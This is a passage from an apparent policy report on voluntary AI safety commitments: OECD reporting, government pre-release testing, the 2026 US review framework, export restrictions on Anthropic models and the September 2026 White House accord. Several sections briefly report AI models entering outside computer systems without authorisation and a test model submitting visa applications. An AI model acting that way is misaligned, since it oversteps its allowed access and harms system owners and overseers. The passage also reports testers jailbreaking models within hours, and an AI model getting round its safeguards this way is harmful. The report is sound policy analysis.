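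The 2026 figures assume that Google filed again, since one American entry on the OECD's list has no name and is probably Google's. At least 16 of the companies that had pledged had not appeared on the list by the end of November, even assuming that every report came from a company that had pledged. They may still file, because the OECD now accepts reports at any time. Nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had not filed again, although more than 12 months had passed for each. Three of the nine, Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, were among the original thirteen.

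Of the twenty Seoul signatories, only six have ever filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia have not filed in either year. All six that filed have also published a safety framework, and none of the eight signatories without a framework has filed. The Chinese signatories may not be eligible, since the OECD accepts reports only from certain jurisdictions. Apart from that, most of the companies that report to the OECD were already reporting elsewhere.

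Most of the growth in the G7 system in 2026 came from organisations far from frontier AI development. The newcomers include RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school has filed in both years. Cohere is the only Seoul signatory among the 19.

### What the answers show

In the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first submissions and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess risks, including adversarial testing and using AI tools to study models' behaviour. According to the OECD's summary, companies that serve consumers publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in contracts. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, added that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had little structure, and that companies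 often named EU legislation as an influence on their practices.

These findings describe what organisations say they do, but some of the answers could be compared with events in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on 15 April, the day after the company released GPT-4.1. In it, OpenAI writes that it "typically" publishes system cards for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. That wording allows for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card, and OpenAI does not list one for it. OpenAI does list the card for Deep Research, but does not mention that it came three weeks late.

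Google (2025) answered the following week, four weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote that it "regularly" publishes model cards and technical reports, and gave Gemini 1.5 as its example. It also called gradual deployment a critical way to reduce risk, and described moving from internal testing to trusted outside testers and then to a small portion of its users. Nothing in the answer indicates that Google had just given an "experimental" model to all its free users within days.

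The OECD asks about an organisation's usual practice, so both companies could answer accurately without mentioning their most recent lapses.

The OECD can get specific answers when it asks specific questions. Its form includes a direct question about programmes to detect insider threats, for which Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI no mark. In April 2025 OpenAI replied that it had a dedicated insider threat team. Nobody has verified this, but OpenAI is now on record with a claim that a whistleblower or a court could contradict.

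### Whether the deadline helped

Google and OpenAI were each due to file OECD answers and publish a model report in the same month. OpenAI filed its answers on the day they were due and Google within about a week, but neither published its model report on time. Differences in how careful companies are cannot explain this, since the same two companies handled both tasks. The OECD answers had a deadline and a named recipient, which may explain it. Their lighter burden may also explain it, because most of the answers describe existing policies and link to existing documents, and no product launch has to wait for them.

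Cost seems a better explanation than the timetable. If the timetable had much force, Amazon would probably not have been six months late, and three of the original thirteen would not have missed the second round. The deadline worked best in spring 2025, when the system was new and the OECD had just named the companies that had promised to take part. Even then, it didn't bring in Meta or xAI, whose model reports critics had found thin or missing.

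The OECD could learn more by adding one question that asks companies when the public got access to each model released in the past 12 months and when its safety report appeared. A company could answer in a few minutes. The OECD would then see whether companies keep filing even when their answers are embarrassing.

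## Government testing before release: from Bletchley Park to the 2026 US review system

A company decides what goes into a model report or an OECD questionnaire, but it gives up some of that control when it lets government experts test a model before release. Governments and leading developers took up this idea at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023. By the following spring the promise seemed to have failed, but several companies now regularly give governments this access.

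### What the companies promised

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree in May 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, that his government could test their latest models before release. Sunak announced the next month that they had committed to "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant in practice. The government asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. The two sides also agreed the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models. They would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer what a model could do with a dangerous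 one.

The Bletchley text was weaker than Sunak's announcement. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that developers and governments share responsibility for safety, and that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. But the statement does not set a minimum time for testing, specify what should follow a worrying result, or oblige any company to hand over a model.

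British ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) said that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan". A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it welcomed "commitments" from the companies to let its new AI Safety Institute test their frontier models before deployment. The companies may have made such commitments in conversation, but the joint statement does not include them.

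### The dispute of spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute access to its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarised the report and the companies' answers. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta replied that it was an American company and should only have to follow American rules. People at other laboratories worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

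The newsletter concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers objected that there might never have been a specific commitment to break. Another thought an informal agreement likely, because the companies had not denied one when reporters asked. An informal agreement also seems the best reading of Clark's answer, since he explained why the promise was hard to keep and didn't dispute that Anthropic had made it. Meta had a better defence, because the Bletchley statement makes each government responsible for arranging outside tests of models "developed within their countries", and Meta develops its models mainly in the United States.

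The institute's own account was more positive but gave a similar count. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentions tests of one frontier model before its deployment and "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one the institute had tested before launch. Two people with knowledge of that test told the magazine that it had found no significant new risks.

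### Access since August 2024

The British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute after Bletchley. The two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before deployment. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. In joint tests, a version of Claude did better than any other model the institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. The tests also found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, TIME reported.

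Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Ministers had originally wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, and the new name emphasized security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments kept testing models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving both institutes early access to o3. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic worked with both governments in the weeks before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026.

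| Model | Release | Government tests before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Early 2024 | British | TIME |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None by the British institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | British | TIME |
| o1 | 2024 | British | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | None by the British institute, which got access afterwards | Google |
| o3 | April 2025 | British and American | Future of Life Institute |
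| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | British | PauseAI UK |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | British and American | Anthropic |

These are only the cases that became public, but they suggest that access became more common after the summer of 2024. Google's lapse with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that access still depended on the company's choice.

### How much the testers see

The access that outside testers get can vary widely. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (copies saved partway through development) as well as the final candidates for release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI also offered versions without the usual safeguards. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. But the assessors worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to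 publish what they had found before release.

OpenAI's terms seem better than usual. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

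The tests of Fable 5 show how much testers can find in a few days. Xander Davies of the British institute wrote on 9 June, the day of the launch, that the team had found a jailbreak for single questions "within a few hours of access". In two more days, the team extended it to some tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Davies as saying that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's account, and went ahead with the launch.

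The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines whether such findings change anything. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and testing organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of these to be significant risks and looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found none that was specific, proportionate and explicitly attributed by the company to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

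The 86 percent figure counts a company as not responding even if it fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the tester, so it doesn't measure how often companies neglected findings. It also covers academic and private evaluations, many of them of models already on sale, so it doesn't isolate government tests before release. There is even less evidence about those tests. TIME reported that the British institute, citing security and intellectual property, often doesn't publish its results or say whether companies acted on them. The institute answers to a government, unlike the auditors that companies are to hire under the September 2026 accord, but the public still learns little from it.

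### The American review framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to devise classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to qualify for review. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because this limited release comes first. The order does not provide for tests of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and it rules out using the section that contains these provisions to create a mandatory licence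 for new models.

The main dispute was over the length of the review. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, raised concerns. Sean Cooksey of BGR thought the final order was substantially the same apart from the shorter review period, and wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

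The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration then discussed it with the companies in private. Because the terms and tests are secret, outsiders cannot check whether a company is following the framework.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

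Within four weeks of the executive order, and before the framework was ready, the government had limited access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, in very different ways.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 June 2026, after release | 26 June 2026, at release |
| Form | Export control order | Request |
| Legal basis | Export Administration Regulations and the law behind them; disputed | None cited |
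| Effect | Anthropic cut off all users | About 20 approved companies had access |
| End | Order lifted on 30 June; access back on 1 July | Probably by mid-July |

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic disagreed, saying that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, known software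 flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

The order relied on a power to require a single company, by confidential letter, to get a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out several weaknesses in this legal basis. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The rules on foreigners inside the United States apply to the "release" of technology or source code, but Fable 5's users never see its weights or code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules exclude finished software from that provision, even though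 skilled people can reconstruct source code from such software.

Other lawyers were somewhat less critical of the order. Lawfare called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", while Just Security considered the power familiar but the breadth of its use unprecedented. A company sued on 23 June. The department then exempted a list of approved organisations, as Tech Policy Press reported, and withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. In July the head of the export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

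OpenAI's restriction had no comparable legal basis. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traces the request to the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. They reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. OpenAI had been briefing the government on GPT-5.6 for a month, including in meetings between Sam Altman and the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

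OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). It had also concluded that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework, so its promise to halt did not apply. The request thus restricted the model more than that promise would have. The restriction seems to have been short. On 18 July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from Sol had already forced Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans, which suggests that ordinary customers could use Sol by then.

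### Why companies kept this promise better

Companies give access largely because they lose little by doing so, unlike a company that honours the stop clause. The British government gave up its request for weights, and it cannot make a company wait for results or act on them. Testing also became easier to arrange. In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI had one AI researcher. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it now lists over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Clark's complaint that testing was hard to implement is less convincing now that the government has more people to do it.

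The institute also offers companies expertise in return. It hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CEPA, an American think tank, credits this expertise with helping to build trust. A team that can break a model's safeguards in hours gives the developer useful information at no charge. Companies may also have had a political motive. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, describes their enthusiasm for voluntary tests as part of an effort to prevent strict American and British rules.

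Companies' repeated dealings with officials probably mattered more than the joint Bletchley statement. A company that refuses access will face the same officials when it releases its next model. It can also grant access without knowing what its rivals will do, whereas a company deciding whether to pause needs to know. CEPA names OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have recently agreed to share models with the British institute before deployment. Three of the four had given Sunak their word in person before Bletchley. Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Mistral and xAI also took part in the Bletchley statement but are not on that list, which may be incomplete. If the statement had made companies cooperate, we would expect more of them to be on the list.

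The institute also depends on the companies. British officials thought it more important to keep them friendly than to press them and risk losing access. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". This gives the institute a reason to ask for little, which makes the companies' promise easier to keep but less valuable.

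Fear of the government can't explain the early improvement in Britain. Its new government had promised binding rules, but Britain has little jurisdiction over the leading American companies. In January 2025, Trump rescinded a US requirement to submit safety test results to the government, yet OpenAI still gave the American institute early access to o3 that spring. These cases are modest evidence that companies can keep a promise without the threat of a penalty when keeping it is a small burden.

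In June 2026, however, the companies' cooperation looked more like obedience to an authority that could punish them than like a pledge that holds by itself. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's best models were still offline under a government order, so OpenAI had just seen what the administration could do to a company that displeased it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained of an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules". According to Build Fast with AI (2026), Anthropic promised after the order to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result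 a "fragile truce".

The order may also have changed how companies view government testing. Anthropic had let both governments test Fable 5 for weeks and still lost the use of its best models over a flaw that other companies reported. A developer could conclude that sharing a model early offers little protection, or that refusing would be even riskier. In Britain, where refusing carries no such risk, companies' willingness to cooperate may still face a harder test, because Irving has not ruled out asking for the model weights again.

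## The September 2026 White House accord: audits promised without an enforcer

The review framework of summer 2026 lets government experts examine a model before its release. In the accord that followed on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promised to check their own models and bring in outside auditors. President Trump signed the accord alongside executives of the six companies.

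### The incidents and the draft

By September 2026, three of the six companies had disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic had reported four such cases (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and OpenAI and Meta had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. Duball writes that a hack of Hugging Face, the AI model host, prompted the new push for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incidents (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

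The disclosures strengthened calls to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September arguing that developers should pace their work on the most capable models. Cherry Martin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI said public fears were justified but argued for self-regulation, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AI needed no new regulations. A Senate bill for mandatory safety reviews failed to advance on the day the companies signed the accord.

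Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the accord, drafted it. He got the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it. A company is unlikely to draft a promise it expects to be burdensome, so if the signatories keep this one, that will be weaker evidence that voluntary commitments hold than if a government had written the terms.

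### Four layers

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
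2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

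This is a sensible structure for catching a problem inside a company. If a model under test reaches an outside system, the monitoring should detect it, and the internal team should ask why the controls failed. The auditor should notice if the team has missed or excused the failure, and the directors should hear about it from someone other than the managers responsible.

The accord has much less detail on what happens if part of this fails. It sets no deadlines or penalties and does not require companies to publish audits. It creates no body to take complaints from the owner of the outside system. It also does not require a company to stop developing a model while it looks for a remedy.

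Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points out that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" just for their regular meetings. Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had breached a commitment worded that way.

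This criticism is right about the main clause but a little too harsh overall, because the signatories do make a promise near the end. They write that, whether or not the law requires these controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The larger problem is that "this" specifies so little that a company with a cursory annual audit and a company with auditors at every training run could both claim to have kept the promise.

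The promise to fix problems may be the most demanding part of the accord. Hiring an auditor costs little for a company like Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to its leaked share prospectus. But if the auditor finds a serious flaw just before a launch, fixing it could take the company months. The signatories did not say how serious a problem must be, how long a company has to fix it, or whether it may release the model in the meantime.

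### Compared with the 2023 text

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, bias | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, models that access systems in unintended ways |
| Timing of checks | Tests of new models | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help with red-teaming; rewards for reporting weaknesses | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
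| Oversight inside the company | Stronger safety teams | A team that checks the controls; a board committee |
| Public reporting | A model report with each significant new model | No promise |
| Cooperation | Sharing information on risks with one another and with governments | Regular meetings to set standards |
| Model weights, labelling of AI content, research on risks to society, society's greatest challenges | A promise on each | No promise |
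| Relation to law | Promises last until similar regulations take effect | Later law possible; companies committed either way |

The companies have become more specific about who should check a model but less specific about what to check it for, except in their promise about models that access outside systems. In 2023 they promised to test how well a model could hack, and the incidents of 2026 showed that they also needed to control what it did during the tests.

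The new layers address a real weakness. SaferAI scored twelve companies in 2025, including all six signatories, and seven of the twelve got a zero on internal audit, so at least one signatory did. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, but the SaferAI scores suggest gaps in other steps.

It is less clear that the accord adds monitoring, meaning a way for outsiders to learn whether a company is keeping its commitments. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. The signatories write that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but unless the reports are published, the public would have to rely on the board's account of the results, much as it now relies on the company's account of its safeguards. The 2023 text was stronger in this respect because its signatories had to publish test results.

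Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had raised a similar concern two weeks before the signing. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Bogen said outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, an obligation to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord assigns responsibilities and includes a general promise to fix problems, but it leaves the standards for later and has no way to tell outsiders about failed checks.

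Eleven of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024 did not sign the accord: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. xAI is the only new signatory. Most of the eleven do not compete at the frontier, so the shorter list does not necessarily weaken the accord. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Zuckerberg had described it as something "the whole industry could come to".

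Both companies publicly expressed concern about safety. Amazon called for stronger testing less than two weeks before the signing, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Microsoft's president put forward the company's own proposals two weeks after the signing, according to AFP's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Still, a signatory that delays a product to fix a flaw has no assurance that either company would do the same.

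### A start, or enough

The signatories and their critics disagree mostly about what should come next. David Sacks wrote on the day of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu observes that he treated the matter as settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Amodei added that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion", which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that the matter was settled.

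In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who wants liability and regulation, argues that the race between developers drives them to unsafe decisions while the American people bear the consequences. Connor Martin makes the related argument that it makes business sense for a company to move money and computing power into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. The accord does not change that calculation, and it corresponds to the row with no penalty in the payoff example from the beginning.

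Liability could give developers a reason to audit their controls without a new regulator. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord might help plaintiffs, because if six leading developers have agreed in writing that a careful company audits its controls, a plaintiff can ask why the defendant did not. But lawsuits come after the harm, and it is hard to prove which company's model caused it or how much damage was done.

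The promise to meet regularly is modestly worded, but it might help companies coordinate a delay. Competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals. Amodei's essay asked the government to waive these restrictions for work on safety. Connor Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not object, although the accord does not say so. If companies can safely discuss a joint delay, they could give one another some of the assurance that was missing from the Seoul stop clause, though they would still need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

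### Do pledges displace law?

Critics worry that voluntary pledges take the place of legislation, and events on the day of the accord gave them some support. Duball calls the accord a "stopgap" for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg had led to the draft, told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. The administration's new AI task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

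However, Congress was already at an impasse and Trump already opposed new rules, so the accord cannot have caused either. At most it made inaction easier to defend, because opponents of a bill could now point to something the companies were doing instead. The Senate bill's failure on the same day is also poor evidence that the accord displaced legislation, since the accord had hardly had time to change anyone's mind.

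Defenders reply that pledges can lead to laws. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to codify the four layers over time. Biden's 2023 executive order built on that year's commitments, and later laws drew on the safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul. But the order lasted only about fifteen months, and Congress did not turn the 2023 commitments into a statute.

A company can also support a pledge and a law at the same time. Two weeks before it signed the accord, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Altman argued for self-regulation that same week. We cannot tell from OpenAI's public statements whether it saw no conflict between the two or supported a law that it did not expect to pass soon.

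The accord has not ended the pressure for legislation. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have made new proposals for regulation, Bill Gates has urged Congress to create a standalone AI regulator, and two senators, one from each party, asked the task force in November for security standards for autonomous AI. Democrats will control the next Congress, so companies would have good reason to offer proposals even if they had signed nothing. A law passed in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the accord had prepared the way for it.

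A pledge can also influence what a law contains. Amodei wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they could see how a company behaves day to day. The accord calls only for an auditor or evaluator and does not mention access. If Congress treats the accord as the industry's agreed position and copies it, the resulting law could be weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But companies that have already hired auditors have less to lose from a law requiring auditors, and may oppose it less.

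So far, the accord seems more likely to have given opponents of legislation a convenient argument than to have stopped a law that would otherwise have passed. Whether it helps prepare a later law depends partly on whether the audit standards are published, since legislators can copy a good standard or learn from a bad one only if they can read it.

### An overseer, and deadlines

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it and helps run a working group on the accord. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to work out how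 the government should handle AI. The window ends in mid-February 2027.

The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, as Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Its leaders then warned developers that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They are also planning a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could supply some of the monitoring that the accord lacks, though it might not alert officials to missed audits.

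The warning carries no penalty, and the task force did not say what it would do to a company that ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false public claim about an audit might bring a penalty under existing law. That penalty would be for the false claim, not for failing to hire an auditor. The companies also had reason to pay attention because in June they had seen the government use a letter to take Anthropic's best models off the market.

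On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan lists from a White House statement.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Present a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
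| Try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. LaCasse describes the deadlines themselves as binding, but the wording supports a weaker reading. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments and that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor.

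The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor could use that month to help set good standards, but it would then be judging controls against rules it had helped write. Because the standards are internal, the six companies may end up with six different ones, as happened with the thresholds after Seoul.

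Even so, the dates are an improvement. After the Seoul commitments set a fixed deadline, companies rushed to publish frameworks. Hiring an auditor is about as easy to verify as publishing a framework, if the company names the firm. LaCasse and Faisal do not name any auditor that a signatory has hired or any board committee that has met, but this is not evidence of a breach because none of the deadlines had passed.

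Two months is too short a time to judge the accord. Companies could meet every December deadline without learning anything from their auditors, and a company that missed one by a week could still carry out a thorough audit. The first strong evidence would be an audit that found a serious problem and led the company to accept a delay or make a change against its commercial interests.

### A standards body and another pledge

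The companies might eventually give auditors a common standard through a separate project. Rubio-Licht reported in mid-September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is private, but it can fine American stockbrokers and expel them from the business. An AI body would add the penalty that the accord lacks if it had similar powers, but not if it only tested models and issued advice.

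The December deadlines do not include setting up such a body. For now, the task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, Faisal reports. The companies can meet there, but at the end of 2024 the Forum's members did not include Nvidia or xAI. They did include Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord.

A day after the companies agreed to the deadlines, the Ditchley Foundation launched the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. LaCasse reports that the principles took two months to negotiate and call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", under human control and protective of the environment. They cover more of AI's effects on society than the White House accord does, but principles this general are hard to break. LaCasse names Microsoft among the signatories, although it had stayed out of the accord in September. That might reflect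 a difference over content or politics, but it is also consistent with companies signing more readily when a pledge requires less of them.

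## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, before and after outside audits

The September 2026 accord adds outside auditors to an AI pledge that has no penalties, but it is too recent for anyone to know what difference they make. The American chemical industry took the same step in 2005, when its Responsible Care programme, which had relied on companies' own reports, began to require outside audits. Economists have compared pollution and accidents at members' plants with those at other chemical plants, both before and after the change.

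### A pledge after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

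The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to take part. The roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution.

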